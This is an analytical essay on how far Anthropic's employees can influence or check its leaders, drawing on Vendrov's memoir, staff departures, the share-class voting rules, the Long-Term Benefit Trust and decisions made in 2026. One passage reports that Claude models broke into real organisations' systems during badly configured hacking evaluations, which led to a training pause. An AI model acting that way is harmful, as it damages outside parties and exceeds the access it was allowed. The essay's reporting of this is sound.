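In this part of the memoir, Vendrov's colleagues answer him persuasively, and nobody tells him to be quiet. They may also have been right, but losing an argument to people who have had years to practise is weak evidence of being wrong. Suppose Vendrov started out 50% confident that the strategy was right. If it was right, he would lose 95% of his arguments about it. If it was wrong, he might still lose 80%, because he was new and his colleagues had heard most of the objections before. One defeat should then have raised his confidence in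 the strategy only from 50% to about 54% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80)), and further defeats by the same arguments should have raised it even less.

Employees also find it hard to dispute claims they can't check. Vendrov lost an argument of this kind before he joined Anthropic. He told a co-founder that the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late, and that the strategy had to rely on the market and civil society. The co-founder said Vendrov was wrong, and that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to accept the job. He had no way to check the claim, and the same is true of many of the facts that matter most to Anthropic's strategy. If the leaders say that officials or rivals have told them something in private, an employee can believe them or not, but can hardly argue.

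Vendrov also made a practical complaint to his manager, that he wasn't getting to work on the projects he cared about. The manager told him to work more hours so that he could do those projects as well as what the company needed. That is a common answer in a busy start-up, but it let Vendrov keep his opinions about what mattered without the company redirecting any effort towards those projects.

His worries became stranger and harder to argue for. One night he lay awake wondering why Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants the character of what a stranger on Twitter had called a traumatised bureaucrat. He thought it was because corporate customers and governments wanted one. He wrote in his journal that he didn't know why this was bad, "but it is". At two in the morning he messaged the stranger, who rang him and then referred him to a friend. The friend said he knew the co-founder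 who had recruited Vendrov and didn't trust him at all.

Someone stuck in arguments with like-minded colleagues could reasonably seek an outside opinion. But an FBI agent had recently told the staff that foreign intelligence agencies were probably already targeting them, and after the second conversation Vendrov considered reporting it to Anthropic's security team. He decided that he had shared no confidential information. An AI company has good reason to worry about spies, but that worry can also make employees nervous about the outside conversations most likely to test the company's reasoning.

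NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* reports that Vendrov wrote in his journal that he did not feel safe at Anthropic, and that he resigned in April 2023. He left before any of his shares had vested and says he had not thought about them while he worked there, which impressed a friend.

He therefore gave up a great deal of money, although he couldn't have known then how much. He now works at Midjourney, which makes AI images, and published the memoir on 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing, when interest in the company was high. He warns that he wrote little down at the time, gives only the gist of conversations and remembers the emotional moments best. Some of his unhappiness may have had little to do with Anthropic's strategy, because that winter a long relationship had just ended, he was still tired from running a start-up, and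 he became very sick over Christmas.

Vendrov is also describing a very small company. According to NDTV, he could walk up to Amodei at an office happy hour and ask him about machine learning. He resigned despite having more access to Amodei than most current staff have.

### What is hard to say to colleagues

Employees may find it harder to contradict one another than to contradict Amodei. Vendrov recalls a lunch at which someone said everyone was there because they were worried about x-risk, the risk that AI will destroy humanity's future. Vendrov's teammate replied that some of them just thought the technology was cool and wanted to build things with it. After an awkward pause, the first speaker nodded and the conversation moved on.

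So even at forty people, the staff did not all agree about why they were there, and one of them could say so. Nobody rebuked the teammate, but nobody took up the point either. NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* reports something similar from unnamed former employees, who said they found it hard to disagree with their colleagues about existential risk because the company had a "house view" of it. Their testimony supports the column's argument that the founders are prone to groupthink, so the columnist had a reason to include it, and the column doesn't say when they worked there or in what jobs.

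Both accounts concern agreement on risk, and people who thought the danger exaggerated would have struggled to speak up. That pressure might even make the staff a stronger check, since it leaves more of them frightened of what the company is building. But it becomes a problem for the strategy if staff treat the belief that rivals are reckless as part of the same consensus. Coxon, who told Axios that the fear of OpenAI and China sometimes felt excessive, seems to have thought they did.

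The *Washington Post* spoke to more than ten current and former employees for its November 2026 report. According to Znews, they said they believed they were working with outstanding colleagues on the world's most urgent problems. Other people who had taken part in discussions with the company told the paper that Anthropic employees often repeated the chief executive's positions. Employees who do this in front of outsiders might sincerely agree with him, or they might be speaking carefully, as representatives of any company would. We would learn more from what they say to friends in private.

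The former employee's description of the company's attitude to power is more revealing. The Week reports it as a remark about what many colleagues believe, but in Znews' translation the speaker says "we". In that version, they saw themselves as responsible people, kept gaining power, and thought they needed more of it because they were acting rightly. If Znews' version is closer to the original, the remark is partly a confession, and people are usually more reliable about reasoning they once shared than about reasoning they only observed. The remark also shows how a shared belief could turn an objection into a point in the company's favour. An employee who complained that Anthropic was becoming too powerful could expect to hear that the power would otherwise go to somebody worse. But the speaker does not describe anyone making that complaint.

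Eccentricity at work doesn't imply disagreement, because people can be odd and still share the beliefs of everyone else there. Daniela Amodei's unofficial slogan is "Keep Anthropic weird", and her brother once came to a developer meeting with a loaf of bread on his head, according to Freedom Bunker.

Agreement on risk may have weakened as the company has grown. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic, all anonymous, told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Their complaint is nearly the opposite of the columnist's. If both are accurate, they may describe different years or different teams. A safety researcher might hear about extinction every day and a new sales recruit only rarely.

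Mrinank Sharma described a vaguer pressure. He led the Safeguards Research Team, which develops protections against misuse of Anthropic's models, until he resigned on 9 February 2026. In the letter he shared with colleagues, *Why I Left Anthropic*, he wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and throughout society, not only at Anthropic. Landymore, in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, found the letter painfully short of specifics. Landymore suspects that many people who resign this way are advertising their next venture, but that motive is hard to see in Sharma's case because he was hoping to study poetry.

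Sharma's letter is weak evidence that anyone punished or ignored dissent. *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Sharma also said he was proud of helping to strengthen the company's internal transparency mechanisms. He apparently thought Anthropic needed such mechanisms and let him improve them.

### Talking to outsiders

Anthropic's staff may speak much more freely inside the company than outside it. A former employee told the *Washington Post* that Anthropic had investigated a leak of Amodei's views on taking money from the Middle East and dismissed the person it identified as the source. Anthropic declined to comment on the investigation, according to Znews's summary of the report.

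The allegation comes from one unnamed person, and it is unclear whether the employee who lost their job had objected to the funding or had first raised the matter internally. Many companies would dismiss somebody for leaking, whatever their motive, so this is not an example of Anthropic punishing disagreement. An employee could presumably have kept their job after saying in the notebook channel that the company should refuse the money.

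Amodei could defend the dismissal as a way of protecting candour. If staff leak what he tells them, he will start speaking to them as he speaks to the press, and they will know less. But the arrangement is hard on employees. They hear the leaders' real reasons on the understanding that they will not repeat them, and if those reasons alarm them, they can only raise their concerns with those same leaders. The public probably knows what Amodei told his staff about Gulf money only because somebody broke that understanding.

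Some former employees have had to keep quiet about agreements that limit what they can say. Neel Nanda, who once worked at Anthropic, described one in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. He had to keep it confidential, apart from some standard legal exceptions and two that he asked for. In the same discussion, he answered a question about the company's policy work. He had heard bits of gossip, both as an employee and since, but wasn't confident that he understood any of it. He had been somewhat sad about public comments in which, as he understood them, Amodei and another founder, Jack Clark, thought it too early to regulate AI.

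Nanda had worked for the company but still learned its position on regulation partly from its leaders' public statements. A researcher who knows one model well may know almost nothing about what the company is telling legislators, so staff can fail to object to something because they have not heard about it. Amodei's fortnightly talks should help, if he chooses to discuss such matters.

### Objections to the strategy

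These accounts suggest that Anthropic welcomes objections to what its leaders say and how they behave, but that it hears objections to its strategy and answers them well without changing anything. Avasare's and Vendrov's stories both fit this pattern, though it rests on very few cases. The table also includes the finance team's complaint that the filters against bioweapons cost too much.

| Objection | What it concerned | What happened |
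|---|---|---|
| Amodei had put something badly at a meeting | Wording | A big debate on Slack |
| Vendrov could not work on projects he believed in | Execution | His manager suggested longer hours |
| The bioweapon filters were reducing profit margins | Execution | Amodei kept the filters |
| Anthropic's safety research would not scale | Strategy | Colleagues gave Vendrov persuasive answers |

None of the four objections is known to have changed a decision. A company can welcome an objection without acting on it, and the two complaints about execution had no more known effect than the one about strategy. If the filters work, it was good for safety that the finance team lost, so we shouldn't assume that a company is better whenever its staff win.

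Vendrov's complaint about the bureaucrats may be a partial exception. He seems to have discussed it mainly with strangers, and it was too vague for anyone to act on. But Anthropic later wrote a long constitution describing how Claude should behave, and hired Carlsmith to help design its character. Somebody there evidently came to think that an assistant's character deserved more attention than customers alone would give it. Nothing connects these decisions to Vendrov, and Claude might be just as much of a bureaucrat as before.

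Current staff have also criticised the strategy in public without losing their jobs. Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence, and Carlsmith said no private company should be imposing such a risk. But both had accepted some version of the company's reasons for continuing, so its leaders could agree with much of what they said and carry on. No witness here describes a better counterexample, such as an employee whose objection stopped or delayed the training of a model. Training decisions are among the things staff are least free to discuss, so we would expect to hear little about such a case even if it had happened.

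There is also an innocent reason why objections to the strategy fail more often. A leader can apologise for a remark in a minute, but changing the strategy would mean giving up products, customers and several years of plans, so leaders should ask for much better evidence before doing it. At Anthropic, the doubter has to find that evidence, which may not exist until it is too late to be useful.

One employee has a way around this. In a forum discussion that began with criticism of the company, *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, a commenter who had joined in 2021 still thought Anthropic was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. They said they would quit if that changed, or if the company crossed any of their "written lines". Someone who has written down in advance what would make them leave only has to notice when it happens, without having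 to win an argument with Amodei. Vendrov had no such list and kept postponing the question until he could argue better.

One limit of this method is that people can change a private line without anyone knowing. This employee plainly supported the company, and also said that many of the critics' factual claims were wrong. A line can also be about the wrong thing. Someone who wrote that they would leave if Anthropic skipped a safety test would stay if it tested every model carefully but sped up the AI race. But if a few hundred employees had lists like this and told one another what was on them, the leaders would have a fairly good idea of how many people would quit over each decision.

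Drake Thomas, who was working on pretraining at Anthropic in October 2024, finds it extremely implausible that the company's leaders are conspiring to deceive employees about the mission while really pursuing profit. He thought some other failure was more likely. His opinion deserves some weight, because such a conspiracy would need many people to keep quiet, and he worked among them. But it doesn't answer Vendrov's criticism, because Vendrov never accused anyone of lying, and the co-founder who told him about Washington may have been sincere.

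### Who speaks

The staff who tell these stories are an unrepresentative sample of Anthropic's employees. A current employee who speaks under their own name usually has the company's approval or is very confident that it won't mind. An employee who got into trouble for objecting is unlikely to talk about it on a podcast. Many staff also have a lot of money in shares they cannot yet freely sell, because the company staggered the dates when they can sell them, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*. If they published a damaging account now, they could reduce the value of their own shares.

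Former employees are also a small group, since few people leave, and those who leave contentedly for another job rarely write essays about it. Journalists then choose among those willing to talk, and an employee who says that meetings are frank and colleagues are pleasant gives them little to report. The hiring manager's text about being "ready for the cult" was repeated around the world, which is unlikely to happen to a recruiter's message about an ordinary interview.

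Public testimony could badly mislead outsiders about how many objectors were dissatisfied with the answer they got. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 1,000 employees have at some point objected to the strategy, and 900 of them were satisfied with the answer. If one in 300 of the satisfied employees and three in 100 of the dissatisfied ones speak publicly, outsiders will hear from three people on each side. They may conclude that half of all objectors were dissatisfied, when the true figure is one in ten.

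The bias could just as easily run the other way. Suppose 500 staff were satisfied and 500 were not. If one in 100 of the satisfied spoke, but confidentiality and money kept all but one of the dissatisfied quiet, outsiders would hear five favourable accounts and one unfavourable one. We don't know any of these rates, so counting accounts is no use. Witnesses' admissions against their own side are more helpful, such as Vendrov's remark that the leaders responded to criticism.

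Anthropic does not seem to have published a survey of what its staff think of its strategy or leaders, though it has surveyed them on other subjects. According to Landymore, the Telegraph quoted an internal survey in which one employee wrote that it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Another expected AI to end up doing everything and make them irrelevant. Staff were evidently willing to tell their employer that its product might ruin their careers. But neither remark is about whether Anthropic should be building it, and without the totals, outsiders can't tell how many employees felt this way.

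## Decisions and departures that test staff influence

Even a survey full of complaints would not require Anthropic's leaders to change anything. Staff who want a different decision can object, refuse to do the work, speak publicly, leave or vote their shares. Whether the leaders have to listen depends largely on how much each of these actions would harm them.

### Refusing, speaking out and leaving

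Leaders lose only the time it takes to answer an objection, as Vendrov found when his colleagues kept winning the arguments. Refusing work disrupts their plans more, but only if nobody else will do it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each qualified engineer independently has a 30% chance of refusing to train a model. If only two people can do the work, both will refuse 9% of the time. If ten people can do it, all ten will refuse about six times in a million. So a few specialists could stop a project by refusing, but most employees would have to act together. Mission-aligned hiring could make even the specialists less likely to refuse. If believers had only a 10% chance of refusing, both people in the pair would refuse 1% of the time.

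Employees who speak publicly can involve legislators, customers and journalists, who may have more power over the company than employees do. But employees risk their jobs if they reveal confidential information, and the company's leaders can respond without changing course, as Amodei did after Coxon resigned.

An employee who leaves deprives Anthropic of their skills but also gives up any further say in its decisions. Anthropic can afford to replace most people, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. But it has few staff for its size, with annual revenue of more than $6.6 million per employee. That average doesn't mean one resignation would cost the company $6.6 million, but it suggests that a large group leaving together could do serious damage.

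Leaders will also resist some demands much harder than others. Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud computing agreements that run for seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that thezvi quotes. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September. Delaying a model by a month would be a small loss by comparison. If Anthropic stopped building new models, it could still use the computers to serve customers or study safety, but it would have to pay for them even if it lost customers to rivals' newer models.

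Some employees could also sue. Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, stockholders with at least $2 million of shares in a listed public benefit corporation can ask a court to enforce its duty to balance profit against its public purpose. Many Anthropic employees own far more than that. But Delaware law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested judgement, so a suit over the decision to build frontier AI would be hard to win.

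### What the founders control

The voting rules give employees a say in one kind of dispute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of stock. Only Classes A, E, F and T are relevant here, because business partners such as Amazon and Google hold most of the fifth class, which generally has no votes.

| Decision | Who makes it |
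|---|---|
| Choosing most of the directors | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through its Class T share |
| Choosing the other directors, and general shareholder votes | The founders, through their Class F share |
| Overruling the trust | The founders and employees together, on thezvi's reading |
| Training or releasing a model | Executives, who answer to the board |

The public buys Class A shares, which have one vote each. The single Class F share has 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many Class A shares the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders could keep this power even after giving away 98% of their shares.

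The seven founders hold the Class F share through a company, Founder LLC, and decide by majority how to vote it. Any four of them can therefore control its votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, although some decisions need a larger majority. Each founder's own Class A shares add another 1.6% of the total votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four founders who agreed would have 56.5% of the total votes (50.1% from the Class F share plus 4 × 1.6%), even if the other three sided with every outside shareholder.

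Employees who own Class A shares could not outvote the founders. They would have to persuade them, and four of the seven would be enough on most matters. Three might also be enough if another founder abstained, because when Founder LLC has no majority, its votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, according to Libnanews' *Who controls the votes after he enters the stock exchange?* (2026). Ordinary shareholders would then decide the result. Such a deadlock seems unlikely, because the seven founders have stayed together since they left OpenAI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes them as close-knit.

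### The trust and the employees' votes

The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It cannot itself dismiss Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*), but it could choose directors who would.

The trust's majority on the board can be weaker than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board on 7 October, before the listing. The trust was entitled to choose four of the seven directors, but one of those seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including both Amodeis. Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He could therefore have prevailed over all three of the trust's directors in a vote on delaying a model if the other two shareholder-chosen directors sided with him.

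In October the trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. thezvi thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety. Trustees with these backgrounds would probably need help to judge whether a test for deception was any good. The directors on the board's safety and risk committee might too. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* identifies them as the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Employees who can explain a model's dangers to these people may have more influence by doing so than by voting.

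Before the listing, Anthropic's charter gave shareholders no way to overrule the trust without its consent. But loops suspected that the unpublished trust agreement let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) had already raised concerns about investors' power over the trust. The founders now need employees' Class E votes to overrule it.

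Those votes matter only when the trust and the founders disagree, but they could protect Amodei even if employees never cast them. Trustees who wanted to stop the training of a model might avoid a confrontation because they expected employees to support the founders.

After OpenAI's staff helped bring Altman back in 2023, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. That assurance looks weaker now that the founders and employees have a formal way to overrule the body that appoints most of the board.

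A majority of employees might not decide such a vote, because Class E votes depend mainly on how much each person has pledged to charity. Suppose 100 early employees have each pledged $100 million of shares and 4,900 others have each pledged $1 million. The early employees would be 2% of the voters but have 67% of the votes. Benjamin Mann has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and people often call him a co-founder, but he is not a member of Founder LLC. If he receives Class E shares like other employees, he could be one of the largest voters among them.

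Employees will eventually lose these votes, because Class E expires with the Class F share, which expires some time after fewer than three of the founders remain in Founder LLC. Libnanews describes a delay of 90 days followed by another 450, or about eighteen months in all, while the Los Angeles Times column on the preliminary prospectus put the delay at about three years. The trust would then be the most powerful voter, and employees would have no special vote to use for or against it.

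### The California bill

In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies, including some from Anthropic, asked California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. Newsom vetoed it at the end of the month.

Anthropic's leaders wanted almost the same thing as the employees who signed. In July the company asked legislators to remove provisions that let the state act against a developer before any harm occurred. The legislators amended the bill, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The employees' letter came nineteen days later, so it can't be why he changed his position, though some of the signatories may have argued for the bill inside the company before then.

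The Anthropic employees who signed went a little further than Amodei, who had not fully endorsed the bill. This fits agreement between staff and leadership better than a check on leadership. Signing was bolder for employees of OpenAI, which opposed the bill. Anthropic's staff would have shown more independence if they had publicly criticised the company in July, when it was asking for weaker enforcement.

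### February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned on 9 February, fifteen days before the company published its revised Responsible Scaling Policy. In his letter, he did not name a decision that he wanted Anthropic to reverse. He may have known in that role that the revision was coming, but it would be a guess to say that he left because of it.

Sharma's departure fits neither the view that employees who believe in the mission check Anthropic's leaders nor the view that they form an echo chamber around them. A resignation can put pressure on leaders if they know what would have persuaded the person to stay, and other employees may then ask for the same thing. Sharma's letter expressed a mood his colleagues could recognise, but it made no demand they could take up. He may have done more to hold the leaders to account by improving Anthropic's internal transparency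 while he worked there than by resigning.

The revised policy dropped the promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. If Packer's model is right, staff loyal to the mission should have defended that promise. Their internal response is not public. Either they objected and failed to save the promise, or they didn't object, probably because they accepted the leaders' reasoning about competition. Kaplan gave that reasoning publicly, but we don't know whether staff had demanded an explanation.

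In the same week, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. A federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to the investment site AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

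Amodei had argued a month earlier, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, that democracies should not use AI for mass surveillance of their own citizens, so staff did not need to force this refusal on him. But if he had been tempted to give in, he would have had good reason to fear the reaction of his staff, many of whom had joined for moral reasons and could easily find other jobs. The refusal is consistent with Amodei and his staff agreeing, though fear of their reaction may also have contributed.

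Anthropic's leaders therefore kept one commitment and dropped another in decisions a few days apart, perhaps because the two put different things at risk. Refusing the Pentagon threatened revenue but left Anthropic free to train its next model. Keeping the promise to pause could have lost the company its place at the frontier. Someone who believed in the race to the top could approve of both decisions, so leaders whose staff held that belief would have faced little resistance to either.

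### Pacing and pausing

Some Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, and the company endorsed it. However many did, they took little risk in signing a letter their employer also supported. We would learn more about staff influence if we knew whether Anthropic's leaders had planned to endorse the letter before they saw how many of their staff wanted it.

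The letter may still have influenced Amodei. Two months later he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay with almost the same title. He could have taken the idea from his staff, or they could have taken it from his talks. The essay did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. The leaders therefore supported staff who wanted a coordinated slowdown, but not any who wanted Anthropic to slow down alone. So the episode mostly shows that staff and leaders agreed, and where they might have disagreed, the leaders' position prevailed.

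On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused training for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards. It had also halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities. Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during badly configured tests, so the leaders had an obvious reason to pause even if no employee asked them to.

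Employees probably found the faults and may well have recommended the pause. That would be ordinary safety work, and it would count as a check on leaders only if they would otherwise have continued. The public information is not evidence of either a check or shared belief in the strategy, because a company with no mission might also stop a test that kept breaking into other people's computers.

The pause could still help staff in later arguments. Anthropic's leaders can no longer say that stopping part of a training programme for a few weeks is impractical, because they have done it. But they stopped to fix how they were training models. An employee who wanted them to stop because he or she thought the next model should not exist would be asking for something quite different.

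### Why staff influence is hard to see

If staff and leaders both want a decision, as they seem to have done over the Pentagon's terms, the decision doesn't show that staff constrained the leaders. If leaders drop a plan because they expect staff to object, there may be no record that the plan existed. Suppose Anthropic's leaders privately abandon 20 plans because they expect trouble from staff, and announce 80 others. Staff object to 10 of those, and the leaders withdraw 2. Staff have then stopped 22 plans, but an observer would see only 2 and conclude that the leaders had ignored four objections out of five. If the leaders had instead abandoned the 20 plans because they were too expensive, staff would have stopped only 2, and the observer would see the same thing. Even the 2 visible withdrawals could mislead, if the leaders changed their minds for some other reason and let staff take the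 credit.

No documented case has emerged of Anthropic's leaders reversing a decision because staff objected. The closest is their decision to drop secret non-disparagement agreements, but the known pressure came from outside the company. Critics objected to the agreements on a public forum in mid-2024, weeks after similar ones caused a scandal at OpenAI. Current employees may have made the same complaint in private, and Anthropic's leaders may have agreed with them, but the company would have had good reason to drop the agreements either way.

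Anthropic could collect better evidence of staff influence on future decisions. Before consulting staff on whether to train or release a model, leaders could write down their plan and give the dated note to the trust. The trustees could later publish how often plans changed after staff commented, without revealing the plans themselves. This count would still miss plans that leaders never wrote down because they knew staff would object.
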